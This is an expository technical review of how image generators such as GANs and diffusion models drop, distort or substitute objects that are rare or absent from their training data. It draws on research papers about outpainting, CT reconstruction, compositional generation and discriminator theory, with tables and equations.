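In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues looked for objects that GANs leave out. Their generators were unconditional, so they made random churches or bedrooms from noise, with no input to match. For each generator, the researchers took 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 real ones. They used a segmentation network to assign every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the average area that each kind covered in the two sets.

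The church generator, Progressive GAN, drew too few pixels of people, cars and fences, although all three were in its training photographs. A generator can therefore leave out an object that is in its training data if the object is hard enough to draw. The resulting image can still be believable, as a photograph of a church with nobody in front of it is. Bau and colleagues concluded that a GAN can skip difficult objects and still produce images of high average quality.

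They also compared three GANs trained on bedrooms. To summarize the differences in one number, they used the formula for FID with object areas in place of Inception features. WGAN-GP, the oldest model, scored 428, Progressive GAN scored 85 and StyleGAN scored 23 (lower is better). Beds, curtains and cushions took up too little area in WGAN-GP's images. StyleGAN got those right, but its doors, wardrobes and people still took up too little area. Because the comparison measures only area, it can't distinguish fewer people from smaller ones.

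Averages also don't show what a generator does with one particular person or fence. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing such objects and searched for the closest image that the generator could make. Searching over the noise worked badly, because the network had too many layers. They therefore divided it into a few early layers and a later part $G_f$, and searched over the numbers that pass between them. Every image that the whole generator G can make is also one that $G_f$ can make:

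$$\mathrm{range}(G)\subset\mathrm{range}(G_f).$$

If even the later part of the generator cannot reproduce a fence, the whole generator cannot either. In the closest images, large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence were missing. Bau and colleagues were surprised that the generator drew the scene as though these objects had never been there, instead of turning them into blurs or noise.

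A search can also miss an image that the generator can make. The researchers tested this on 100 images from the generator itself, and the search recovered them almost perfectly. A failed search is therefore a less likely explanation for the missing people, though still a possible one. Objects that never appear in the training data can disappear in the same way. For example, Friedman and Weiss's bird generator rebuilds photographs of cars without the car.

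### The dog without a body

Some generators draw part of an unfamiliar object. *Test-Time Scaling with World Models for Spatial Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MindJourney, a system that helps a vision-language model answer questions about space, such as how a scene will look after a few steps forward. A video diffusion model receives one photograph and a list of camera movements, each a step of 25 centimetres or a turn of 9 degrees, and generates the views along the way. Much of a new view may lie outside the original photograph or behind something in it, so the task resembles outpainting.

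The researchers trained their own video model on 50,000 simulated walks through indoor scenes, 10,000 real videos of homes and 10,000 real outdoor videos. People and animals were rare or absent in this data. They report that people and animals often come out with severely distorted shapes or textures. One failure case is a photograph of a dog whose body is missing from the generated views. The researchers attribute these failures to the lack of examples, and add that living things are hard to learn because they bend and change pose.

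Generators can also get the scene around an object wrong. In a real photograph unlike the training scenes, the model misinterpreted the layout and extended a boundary incorrectly. Yang and colleagues say such errors are most common in complex real places whose lighting, textures or layout did not occur in training. The model also sometimes produced warped textures and unnatural edges in areas hidden from the original camera. They suggest that these flaws come from too little context and unfamiliar data.

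The errors may also affect the answers. With GPT-4o as the language model, accuracy on real photographs was highest when the system searched two steps ahead and dropped slightly at three. On simulated scenes, which are closer to the training data, accuracy kept rising. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the video model, which does poorly on outdoor views once the camera has moved far from the starting point. But the real set has only 150 questions, so one wrong answer changes accuracy by two-thirds of a percentage point, and a slight drop could be chance. With the usual three steps, the generated views still raised GPT-4o's accuracy on real photographs from 60.3% to 68.0%. The language model rates each view and discards those with low scores, which may have limited the harm from bad ones.

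### A yacht with no suitable code

In *In&Out*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2021) outpainted pictures with a search like that of Bau and colleagues. They first trained a GAN on scenery to generate a picture in four patches, all from one latent code, a list of numbers that determines the content. Given the left half of a photograph, their program looks for a code whose two left patches match it, then generates the two right patches from the same code.

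The search has to do more than match the known half. It also penalises codes that are far from those used in training:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=(v-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu).$$

Here v is the code, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes during training. The penalty is zero at the mean and grows as the code becomes more unusual.

For a photograph of an ordinary beach, the search can find a code that matches the known half and has a low penalty. Cheng and colleagues show three photographs where this failed, with a coconut tree, a villa and a yacht, and explain that the search found no proper code for out-of-distribution inputs. An ordinary code does not reproduce the yacht, while an unusual one may reproduce it but comes from a region where the generator had no training. The known half can then look right while the new half does not fit it.

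In an experiment without the penalty, the search chose unusual codes that matched the known half of each picture too closely and made the rest worse. Some pictures had an obvious seam between the halves, and others repeated the known half in the new area. When the program made two versions of each picture, removing the penalty raised FID from 30.3 to 36.6. The test photographs showed the kind of scenery the model had trained on, so without the penalty, codes can become unusual even when the inputs are familiar.

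In a second version of the system, the user assigns a label to each new patch. This version failed on the basin of a fountain, although "fountain" was one of its training labels. A label covers many things, and the training images labeled "fountain" may not have included a basin like that one. The system also failed when the user asked for a tower next to a valley. The training data had both, but seldom in the same picture. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often either failure occurs.

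### Face models tested on animals

*A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) measured how much quality a model loses on unfamiliar images. The researchers trained models on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, then tested them on more portraits from CelebA-HQ, faces from another collection, FFHQ, and animals from a third, AFHQ. In each test, a method had to restore an image after the researchers had blurred it, shrunk it or deleted random pixels, and then added noise.

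They compared two approaches. The older one writes the damage as an operation A, so that the damaged image is x = Ay plus noise, and looks for the image that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|Ay-x\|^2+\lambda R(y).$$

The first term keeps the result consistent with the input. The second, the regularizer, penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. The regularizers in this benchmark are small learned networks. WCRR has about 10,000 parameters and LSR about 4 million. The newer approach uses a diffusion or flow-matching model as the prior, and the diffusion models here have about 80 million parameters. One such method, DiffPIR, repeatedly denoises the current image, adjusts the result to match the input, and adds some noise back.

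The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. For images with values from 0 to 1, it equals −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so higher is better and a drop of 3 decibels means the error about doubles. The first three columns of numbers are for removing blur, and the last three are for enlarging an image four times.

| Method | Prior | Blur: CelebA-HQ | Blur: FFHQ | Blur: AFHQ | 4×: CelebA-HQ | 4×: FFHQ | 4×: AFHQ |
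|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPIR | diffusion | 30.6 | 28.2 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 24.2 | 22.9 |
| DPS | diffusion | 30.3 | 27.9 | 25.7 | 25.8 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| RED-diff | diffusion | 30.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 24.3 | 23.5 |
| DMPlug | diffusion | 28.2 | 24.5 | 23.0 | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.1 |
| PnP-Flow | flow matching | 32.0 | 29.7 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 25.3 | 23.9 |
| WCRR | regularizer | 30.6 | 28.9 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 23.5 |
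| LSR | regularizer | 31.2 | 29.4 | 27.7 | 25.7 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| PnP-LSR | regularizer, general photographs | 31.4 | 29.9 | 27.8 | 26.0 | 24.6 | 23.9 |

Every method did worse on animals than on celebrities, but not all of that loss comes from unfamiliarity. PnP-LSR learned from general photographs rather than portraits, and it still scored 3.6 decibels lower on animals when removing blur. Animal photographs are probably harder to restore, perhaps because fur has so much fine detail. PnP-LSR's loss is therefore a rough baseline for the diffusion methods, which lost between 4.0 and 5.2 decibels on the same task. Unfamiliarity seems to account for only a small part of their loss there.

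The difference is larger for fourfold enlargement, which requires filling in more missing detail. PnP-LSR lost 2.1 decibels and the two regularizers trained on portraits lost 1.8 and 1.9, while DiffPIR lost 4.0. DiffPIR was ahead of LSR by 1.1 decibels on celebrities but behind it by 0.9 on animals. Even on FFHQ, another set of human faces, DiffPIR lost 2.7 decibels and LSR only 1.3.

DiffPIR still scored better than LSR on animals by another measure, LPIPS, which compares the output with the true image using the features of a classification network. Lower scores are better. On enlarged animals, DiffPIR scored 0.460 and LSR 0.630, a much smaller lead than on celebrities, where they scored 0.106 and 0.420. DiffPIR's sharper textures still helped its LPIPS score on animals, although its pixels were further from the true image than LSR's.

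Denker and colleagues also checked whether each result was consistent with its input. They applied the blur to the restored image, compared it with the blurred photograph, and divided the squared difference by the amount expected from noise alone. A value well above 1 would indicate a mismatch. DiffPIR scored 0.98 on celebrities and 0.99 on animals, even though its PSNR was 4.5 decibels lower on the animals. Many different sharp images look nearly the same once blurred, so a wrong restoration can pass this check.

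In a further test, the researchers cut a large box out of a picture and had each method fill it. On celebrity portraits, DiffPIR and DPS drew convincing faces, while the regularizers left a smooth, unrealistic patch. On a photograph of a cat, DiffPIR, whose prior covers only human faces, substituted a human face for the missing region, even though cat fur surrounded it. Denker and colleagues say that diffusion methods frequently do this on animals, but they give no count.

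The regularizers filled the gap in the cat with another smooth patch. Denker and colleagues point out that these smooth patches are easy to recognise as failures. They don't say this about the human face, but most people would recognise that as a failure too.

### Invented structure in scans

People can tell that a cat should not have a human face, but they don't know from memory what the inside of a particular walnut looks like. Denker and colleagues used walnuts as their main test objects in simulations of computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs a slice through an object from X-ray measurements at many angles. Measurements from 128 angles nearly determine the slice, but many different realistic slices fit the measurements from only 8.

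At 8 and 16 angles, the diffusion and flow methods produced sharp slices with invented structure that bore no relation to the real walnut, while the regularizers smoothed the slices. All of these models had trained on walnuts, so the cause was missing information, as with the close-ups, and not an unfamiliar object. Such inventions are hard to detect. At 16 angles, PnP-Flow had a PSNR of 27.6, 2 decibels below LSR, or about 1.6 times the squared error. Yet it scored slightly better than LSR on LPIPS (0.039 against 0.041) and on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity where higher is better (0.913 against 0.900). Its slices also fitted the X-ray measurements to within the expected noise.

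The researchers then kept the walnuts as test images and retrained the models on celebrity portraits, artificial images made of ellipses, and CT scans of human organs. This is a cleaner test than the one with animals because the difficulty of the test images stays the same. The table shows the PSNR for walnuts scanned at 32 angles.

| Method | Trained on walnuts | Portraits | Ellipses | Organ scans |
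|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCRR | 29.1 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 28.3 |
| LSR | 31.9 | 29.4 | 25.2 | 26.6 |
| DiffPIR | 30.9 | 27.6 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| PnP-Flow | 31.2 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 22.4 |
| DPS | 25.8 | 24.0 | 23.9 | 19.4 |

The smallest model, WCRR, lost at most 2.6 decibels. DiffPIR lost 9.5 when trained on organ scans, an almost ninefold increase in squared error. DiffPIR did much better when trained on images of celebrities, so training images from the same kind of machine are not necessarily the closest match. Denker and colleagues suggest that large models are more fragile because they reproduce their training data more strictly. LSR only partly fits that explanation, because it lost 6.7 decibels when trained on ellipses, slightly more than DiffPIR's 6.2.

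The researchers also varied the prior's weight relative to the measurements, using the models trained on ellipses. As the weight grew, ellipses gradually replaced the walnut in the images from the diffusion and flow methods. Of these methods, only DiffPIR kept some of the walnut's structure. A developer who increases the prior's weight to suppress noise may therefore get more of this substitution.

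A much larger model did not solve the problem. Denker and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3.0, a general text-to-image model, with a description of a CT image of a walnut. At 32 angles it reached 26.8 decibels, a lower score than DiffPIR trained on celebrity portraits. This is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which makes it harder to match the measurements. The researchers note that much larger models and datasets might change their results.

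In medicine, the unfamiliar feature may be the reason for the scan. A prior trained on mostly healthy organs could replace a rare lesion with ordinary tissue, and the result would look like a normal scan. Denker and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, InverseBench, which found that diffusion priors often fail to recover unexpected features in the test data. For scientific and medical images, they prefer a visible blur, because a reader can recognise it as a failed reconstruction, while a convincing invention can lead to a wrong interpretation. Their results show how a scan could mislead a doctor. They don't measure how often this would happen, because the tests used walnuts rather than patients and, as Denker and colleagues say, the set-up does not match any clinical use.

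A strong prior also helps when the object is familiar and the scanning angles are slightly wrong. In another test, the true angles differed by up to 0.7 degrees from those that the methods used. All the models had trained on walnuts. At 32 angles, LSR lost 3.2 decibels and PnP-Flow lost 2.3, which put PnP-Flow ahead. Denker and colleagues think that PnP-Flow's detailed prior for walnuts helped it compensate for the wrong angles.

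## When generators reach beyond their training data

Generators handle some unfamiliar inputs well. Isola and colleagues trained pix2pix to turn outlines into photographs of shoes and handbags, using outlines that an edge-detection program had traced from real photographs. The models also worked on many hand-drawn sketches, although the training data contained none. *Instance-Conditioned GAN* (2021) describes a generator that takes a class label and an example picture. Given the label "camel" and a picture of a snowy scene, it generated camels in snow, a combination missing from its training data.

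In both cases the parts were familiar and only their arrangement was new. A hand-drawn handbag may be lopsided, but any short stretch of its outline looks much like part of a traced one. The camel generator had trained on camels and on snow. A yak is harder for a generator that has never trained on one, because rearranging familiar parts may not produce a yak. When it doesn't, the generator is likely to substitute something it has trained on.

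### Images as patchworks

On paper, a diffusion model should not be able to rearrange anything. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a model with the lowest possible training error could only reproduce its training images. Write $y_t$ for the noisy image and $y^{(1)}, y^{(2)}, \dots$ for the training images. The ideal score function is

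$$s_t(y_t)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_i W_i(y_t)\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y^{(i)}-y_t\right).$$

The weight $W_i(y_t)$ is the probability that $y_t$ is a noisy copy of training image i, and each term pulls $y_t$ towards one training image. As $y_t$ gets closer to, say, image 12, that image's weight rises and its pull gets stronger. In the end image 12 has all the weight, and the model outputs a copy of it.

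Trained networks usually fall short of this ideal, and Kamb and Ganguli explain how this produces new images. They studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Such a network is local, meaning its output at one pixel depends only on a patch around that pixel, and it applies the same rule at every position except near the borders. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best score function under these two restrictions. The formula keeps its form, but each pixel has its own weights, which come from comparing the patch around it with every patch of that size in the training set. The left side of an image can therefore move towards a patch from one photograph while the right side moves towards a patch from another.

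Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal formula can output only those two images, while the local formula can output any pattern in which every pixel has the same colour as most of the patch around it. This includes a huge number of patterns made of blobs and stripes.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. They fitted only the patch size at each noise level. The patches start large and shrink to less than about five pixels by the end. They used four datasets of small, simple images: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and celebrity faces. For the best-matching network on each dataset, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes,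 such as trousers with three legs. The last denoising steps use patches too small to contain both legs, so nothing in those steps keeps the number of legs right.

The match is weaker for networks with attention layers. These layers connect distant parts of an image and are common in diffusion models. For one such network, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies whole images. In the largest group of examples, the network's output looked like a tidier version of the patchwork, with one coherent object separated from its background.

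The theory also has a consequence for objects with new parts, although Kamb and Ganguli did not test it. They proved that each pixel in the finished image has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings. A local model trained only on grey photographs could therefore never output a red pixel. A model trained without yaks could come closer to producing one, because the horns could come from patches of cows and the coat from patches of bears. The early steps use large patches, so the overall outline would have to resemble something in the training set, perhaps a cow. The result would be a shaggy cow, which is similar to a yak. But if an object's patches resemble nothing in the training set, as might happen with a rare lesion in a scan, the model would substitute the closest familiar patches.

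### Why some patchworks look right

Later work by Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, traces the locality to the training images rather than the convolutions. Some pixels in a dataset correlate much more strongly than others, and the best linear denoiser, which uses no convolutional network, shows a similar locality. The pattern looks very different on specialised datasets. If this explanation is right, a model trained on one kind of image may learn to divide pictures up in a way that works badly for other kinds.

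Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither the data nor the locality is a sufficient explanation. They trained several versions of a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for diffusion models, on the same 1,000 celebrity faces. Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, which widens the area that each output pixel depends on. The usual version, with three pooling layers, produced fairly realistic new faces. With four, the network mostly copied training faces, and with two it produced badly distorted ones. A version with fewer channels, and so less capacity, produced blurry faces even though its output pixels depended on the same area as in the usual version. A model's ability to recombine its training images sensibly therefore depends on whether its design suits those images. However, copying is much easier with a training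 set as small as 1,000 faces.

The square patches of the original theory are also a simplification. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, replaced them with weights that can fade gradually with distance, and fitted these to a trained network. With these weights and some extra training images, the formula produced output closer to that of real diffusion models on three datasets. They also point to an earlier finding that two diffusion models trained on separate parts of one dataset often produce nearly the same image from the same noise. This suggests that the models learn patterns that both parts share, rather than basing each new image on a few particular training photographs.

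*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the explanation to diffusion models that use discrete rather than continuous values. The paper covers only local networks and leaves attention for later work.

### More objects than in training

The models in those tests mostly had no detailed input to follow. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tested whether a conditional diffusion model can draw more objects than any of its training images contained. The images came from CLEVR, a program that renders simple coloured shapes on a plain surface. Each model trained on 1.5 million images with one to three objects, then received up to 12 locations and had to put an object at each.

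Bradley varied how the models received the locations. One design used a grid with a mark for every object. A second used the same grid but marked only one object, chosen at random, and a third listed the coordinates of every object. The table shows the largest number of objects that each design could handle.

| Input | Standard network | Network forced to be local |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, every object marked | 7 | not tested |
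| Grid, one object marked | 2 | 9 |
| List of all coordinates | 3 | 9 |

The full grid and the list describe the same locations, and the training images were the same. The model reached seven objects with the grid but only three with the list, so the training data alone doesn't determine which new arrangements a generator can handle.

Bradley found that in the successful model, each part of the image responded mainly to the marks near it. Such a model can draw seven objects by repeating local tasks it learned in training. In the two failing models, parts of the image also responded to distant marks or didn't respond to nearby ones, so seven marked locations together formed an input unlike any in training.

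To test whether locality was the cause, Bradley built a version that denoises one patch at a time and receives only the marks inside that patch. This version succeeded when trained on the same images with which the standard network had failed. When Bradley enlarged the patches to the size of the whole image, the failure returned. After training on images with a single object, the standard network drew exactly one object whatever the input, while the local version drew up to five, though some merged.

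The limits in the table come from a deliberately generous measure. When asked for seven objects, the standard grid model drew exactly seven in 79% of its images. When asked for nine, the local model with the grid drew exactly nine in 34% of its images and ten in another 31%. The local model with the list drew exactly nine in 22%. The list version also placed objects poorly, even when there were three or fewer.

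Text-to-image models are harder to analyse because a word such as "watercolour" affects every pixel. Bradley asked SDXL, a widely used model from 2023, for a horse in the centre, with a dog to its left and a cat to its right. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the correct places. Each word had about the same influence everywhere in the image, so "left" did not act mainly on the left side. Concepts were more separate inside the network. Bradley compared the network's internal responses to animals, art styles, foods and accessories, and found similarities of 0.41 to 0.47 within a category but only 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. This partial separation may help SDXL combine a familiar animal with a familiar style, but it does not guarantee that a combination will work, and Bradley calls the evidence suggestive.

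### Combining conditions mathematically

If a model has learned rooms with a couch and rooms with a painting, it may seem possible to calculate what rooms with both look like. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, studied this approach and found that it often fails where it would be most useful. They start with several conditions a, each with its own distribution of images $p_a(y)$, and combine them by multiplication:

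$$p_w(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_a p_a(y)^{w_a}.$$

This is a geometric combination. The weights $w_a$ determine how much each condition counts, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the room, the couch and the painting each have a weight of 1 and the empty room has a weight of −1:

$$p_w(y)\propto\frac{p_{\text{couch}}(y)\,p_{\text{painting}}(y)}{p_{\text{empty}}(y)}.$$

Dividing by the distribution of empty rooms stops the walls and floor from counting twice. In terms of score functions, the multiplication and division become addition and subtraction, $s_{\text{couch}}+s_{\text{painting}}-s_{\text{empty}}$. A developer can combine the three learned score functions this way at each denoising step without training on a room with both objects.

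The combined distribution can lie where none of these score functions had much training. In the simplest experiment, each "image" is a pair of numbers. In the base distribution, both numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One condition raises the variance of the first number to 10, and the other does the same for the second number. The formula adds the inverse variances under the two conditions and subtracts the base's, so the first number has an inverse variance of 1/10 + 1 − 1 = 1/10. The same calculation applies to the second number, so the target has a variance of 10 in both.

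In about 10% of the target's points, both numbers are more than √10 ≈ 3.2 away from zero. Under either condition alone, such points make up only about 0.05% of the training data. A score function can therefore be accurate on almost all of its training data and still be badly wrong at these points.

This is the estimation error. A separate sampling error arises even with perfect score functions, because adding noise to images and combining their distributions do not give the same result in either order. The sum of the score functions is correct for clean images but generally wrong at intermediate noise levels. Take two distributions with variances of 0.1 and 10 and give each a weight of ½. The correct combination has a variance of about 0.2, but a sampler that adds the score functions at every step can end up with a variance of 1. If $\tilde p$ is what the sampler produces and $\hat p_w$ is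 the exact combination of the learned distributions, then for any measure of distance d,

$$d(\tilde p,p_w)\le \underbrace{d(\tilde p,\hat p_w)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{d(\hat p_w,p_w)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

Feynman-Kac correction reduces the sampling error. It denoises several candidates at once and calculates a weight for each from the score functions. It repeatedly replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones, so it has no effect when there is only one candidate.

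Soiffer and colleagues tested the method with learned score functions and with exact ones, which contain no estimation error. The table gives the distance between the samples and the target (lower is better) for models trained on 10,000 examples. "Separate" means that the conditions affect different numbers independently, as a couch and a painting affect different parts of a room, so there is no sampling error to correct.

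| Target | Conditions | Learned, 1 candidate | Learned, 16 | Learned, 256 | Exact, 1 | Exact, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | separate | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Familiar | interacting | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Unfamiliar | separate | 0.395 | 1.970 | 2.821 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| Unfamiliar | interacting | 0.852 | 2.012 | 2.832 | 0.638 | 0.082 |

The correction cuts the error in the last row from 0.638 to 0.082 with exact score functions, but more than triples the error with learned ones. The method calculates the weights from the score functions, so it copies the wrong candidates where those functions are wrong, and adding candidates gives it more chances to do so.

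The unfamiliar targets are more spread out, so the familiar and unfamiliar rows are not directly comparable. With separate conditions, even exact score functions give errors of 0.112 for the unfamiliar target and 0.035 for the familiar one, because finite samples vary. With one candidate, the learned model's error is about 3.5 times this minimum for the unfamiliar target and about 2.1 times for the familiar one. Without the correction, novelty therefore increases the error moderately relative to this minimum, and "catastrophic" better describes the corrected results.

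Increasing the training set from 100 to 10,000 examples lowered the error for the unfamiliar target with separate conditions from 0.97 to 0.39, still well above the minimum. Training a separate model for each condition gave a higher error (0.76), perhaps because a shared network's errors partly cancel.

Estimation error doesn't always dominate from the start. In another experiment, where the data formed several clusters, the error for an unfamiliar target fell from 3.96 with one candidate to 2.17 with 16, because the sampling error was large and some correction helped. The error then rose to 2.67 with 256 candidates.

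### Couches, paintings and coffee tables

Soiffer and colleagues then used a text-to-image model to make pictures of rooms that were empty or contained a couch, a second object, or both. They filtered the pictures until they had 2,000 of each kind. The second object was either a framed painting, which hangs on the wall away from the couch, or a coffee table, which takes up floor space that the couch could occupy.

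When rooms with both objects were common in training, the uncorrected method usually combined the couch and the painting well but often failed with the couch and the table. With 16 candidates, both pairs appeared. When rooms with both objects made up only 1.7% of the training images for each condition, images often showed only the couch or only the painting, and the couch and the table never appeared together. The furniture was often warped, and the correction tended to make this worse. The paper shows sample images but gives no success counts.

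The missing pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the training proportions given in the paper do not lead to the intended target. In the harder setting, the couch condition has 95% rooms with only a couch and 1.7% of each other kind. The other two distributions have 95% rooms with only the second object and 95% empty rooms, again with 1.7% of each other kind. The formula gives 0.017 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.017 for rooms with both objects and 0.95 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.95 for rooms with only a couch, and the same 0.95 for rooms with only the second object. After rescaling, rooms with both objects have less than 1% of the probability, so if the experiment used these proportions, even a perfect sampler would almost never show them. The warped furniture is still a failure, since no kind of training room contained it.

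Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some realistic settings, no method applied only at generation time can efficiently produce the right samples. They have not proved this, and their experiments cover one correction method and fairly small models with ordinary training. A better method might avoid the regions where the score functions are unreliable. They recommend changing the network's training or design instead, for example by using models that represent each object separately.

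Bradley's local network is a change of this kind, and it may explain why the two studies' results differ so much. In the experiment with pairs of numbers, the model receives both numbers together and has little training on pairs where both are large. A network that handled each number separately, using only the condition that affects that number, would have plenty of training on large values of each. It could then combine two familiar values into an unfamiliar pair. This works only if the parts really are independent, which is a better assumption for a couch and a painting than for a couch and a coffee table.

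### Labels that conflict with the photograph

Success rates are also available for a more practical case. Karimi Dastjerdi and colleagues let users choose a scene label for the panoramas that ImmerseGAN generates from a photograph. Normally, a scene-classification network extracts a list of features from the photograph to guide the generator. When the user picks a label such as "corridor", a program adjusts these features over about 2,000 steps until the classifier assigns them that label. The generator then builds the rest of the panorama from the adjusted features.

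The researchers applied 45 target labels to each of 1,000 test images, which gave 45,000 panoramas. They cropped each panorama to the view directly behind the camera, where every pixel is generated, and passed that view to the classifier. They counted a result as a success if the target label was among the classifier's ten most likely labels out of 365.

| Photograph | Outdoor target | Indoor target |
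|---|---|---|
| Outdoor | 52.8% | 19.0% |
| Indoor | 34.1% | 37.2% |

The fall from 52.8% to 19% combines two effects. Indoor targets lowered the figure by about 15 percentage points for either kind of photograph, which Karimi Dastjerdi and colleagues attribute to a training set with more outdoor scenes. A mismatch between photograph and target lowered it by about another 18 points in either direction. This second drop is a fairly clean measure of the effect of an unusual combination, because the generator had trained on both kinds of scene but rarely or never on a combination such as a street that turns into an artist's loft.

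Some of these failures may be reasonable. A panorama that joins a street to a loft has to look plausible as a single place, so a generator that ignores the label may produce the more realistic picture. The grading is also lenient, and the same classifier guided the generator and graded its results. An image could contain the features that the classifier responds to without looking like the target to a person. The experiment predates current text-to-image models, which have far larger training sets.

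### What larger training sets change

Training on more images can solve the problem for users without the model going beyond its training data. A dataset of billions of captioned images probably includes yaks, and perhaps horses in operating rooms, so a model trained on it can generate a recognizable yak. The same model may still fail on an animal that the dataset lacks.

A broader dataset covers individual objects more easily than combinations of them. A list of 1,000 objects gives 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, even without counting differences in position or style. A dataset can include many photographs of every object and still miss most of the sets of three. Large models therefore also need to recombine what they have learned, and it is hard to measure how well they do this when only the company knows the training data. As Bradley points out, a convincing picture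 of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks may show that a model can combine ideas, or only that it trained on such pictures.

To get around this, Bradley also examined a text-to-image model trained on a known collection of Flickr photographs. It could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that was definitely not in the collection. This is real generalisation, but as with the camel in snow, the model was combining ordinary things. Removing only pictures of yaks in snow from the training data would also test this kind of recombination. To test whether a model can draw an object with new parts, researchers would have to remove every picture of that object, along with pictures of close relatives that share its parts.

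Newer models do not necessarily produce a wider range of images either. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated 500 images for each of 200 categories from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The researchers then trained classifiers on the generated images alone and tested them on real photographs. Newer models followed prompts better, but when the prompt was only the category name, classifiers trained on their images did worse.

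The researchers attribute this partly to a loss of variety. They measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image close to them in a recognition network's features, and found that newer models concentrate on a narrow range of attractive pictures. Fine texture had also become less realistic, while overall shapes were less affected. Detailed captions made the generated images more useful for training, but the images still varied too little.

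A model may have trained on unusual examples and still rarely produce them, much as the church generator that Bau and colleagues studied left out people who were in its training photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that models that follow prompts better can produce less varied images, so a high score on an ordinary prompt benchmark is weak evidence that a model can handle unusual subjects. They tested standard categories, not rare objects or strange combinations, and none of their models dates from 2026, so their results don't show how often current models fail on rare requests.

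## What a discriminator's score measures

A GAN's discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Its score measures how common an image is in the real data compared with how often the generator produces it. The score is therefore an unreliable way to detect these failures, since it can be high for a wrong output and low for a correct one.

### The ideal score

Consider a fixed generator, and leave out the input for now. Let p(y) be the probability of image y in the real data and q(y) the probability that the generator produces it. (Pixel values are continuous, so strictly these are densities and the sum below is an integral, but the argument is the same.) Training the discriminator raises

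$$V=\sum_y\bigl[p(y)\log D(y)+q(y)\log(1-D(y))\bigr].$$

If the discriminator is flexible enough to give every image its own score, each term can reach its maximum separately. The slope of a term is p(y)/D(y) − q(y)/(1 − D(y)), which is zero when

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}.$$

If a discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated images, its ideal score for an image is the fraction of that image's appearances that are among the real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this in 2014, and *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same argument for diffusion models that generate text. For example, if an image appears 30 times in a large batch of real images and 10 times in an equally large batch of generated ones, its ideal score is 30/40, or 0.75.

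*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that a high score marks a kind of image that the generator produces too rarely, and a low score marks one that it produces too often. A good image can therefore get a low score. Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, trained an ordinary GAN on 100,000 points that formed seven clusters around a circle, and the generator collapsed to one cluster. If the clusters were equally large and the generator copied its one cluster exactly, an ideal discriminator would give points in that cluster a score of (1/7)/(1/7 + 1), or 0.125, and points in the other six a score of 1, although the points in all seven are equally real.

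### Why the rarity of the input cancels

A conditional discriminator scores pairs, and the real and generated pairs take their inputs from the same dataset. The probability of a real pair is p(x)p(y|x) and that of a generated pair is p(x)q(y|x). Stoller, Ewert and Dixon (2019), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks from Incomplete Observations using Factorised Discriminators*, point out that the inputs are the same on both sides. The factor p(x) therefore appears in every term and cancels:

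$$D^*(x,y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)+p(x)\,q(y\mid x)}=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)+q(y\mid x)}.$$

The ideal score does not depend on how rare the input is. Suppose p(y|x) and q(y|x) are both 0.02 for some input and output. If the input makes up a tenth of the data, the real and generated pairs each have a probability of 0.002, and the score is 0.5. If it makes up a millionth, each pair has a probability of 0.00000002, and the score is still 0.5.

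A trained discriminator has to estimate this score from examples. A million training pairs contain about 100,000 examples of the first input but only about one of the second, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none of the second.

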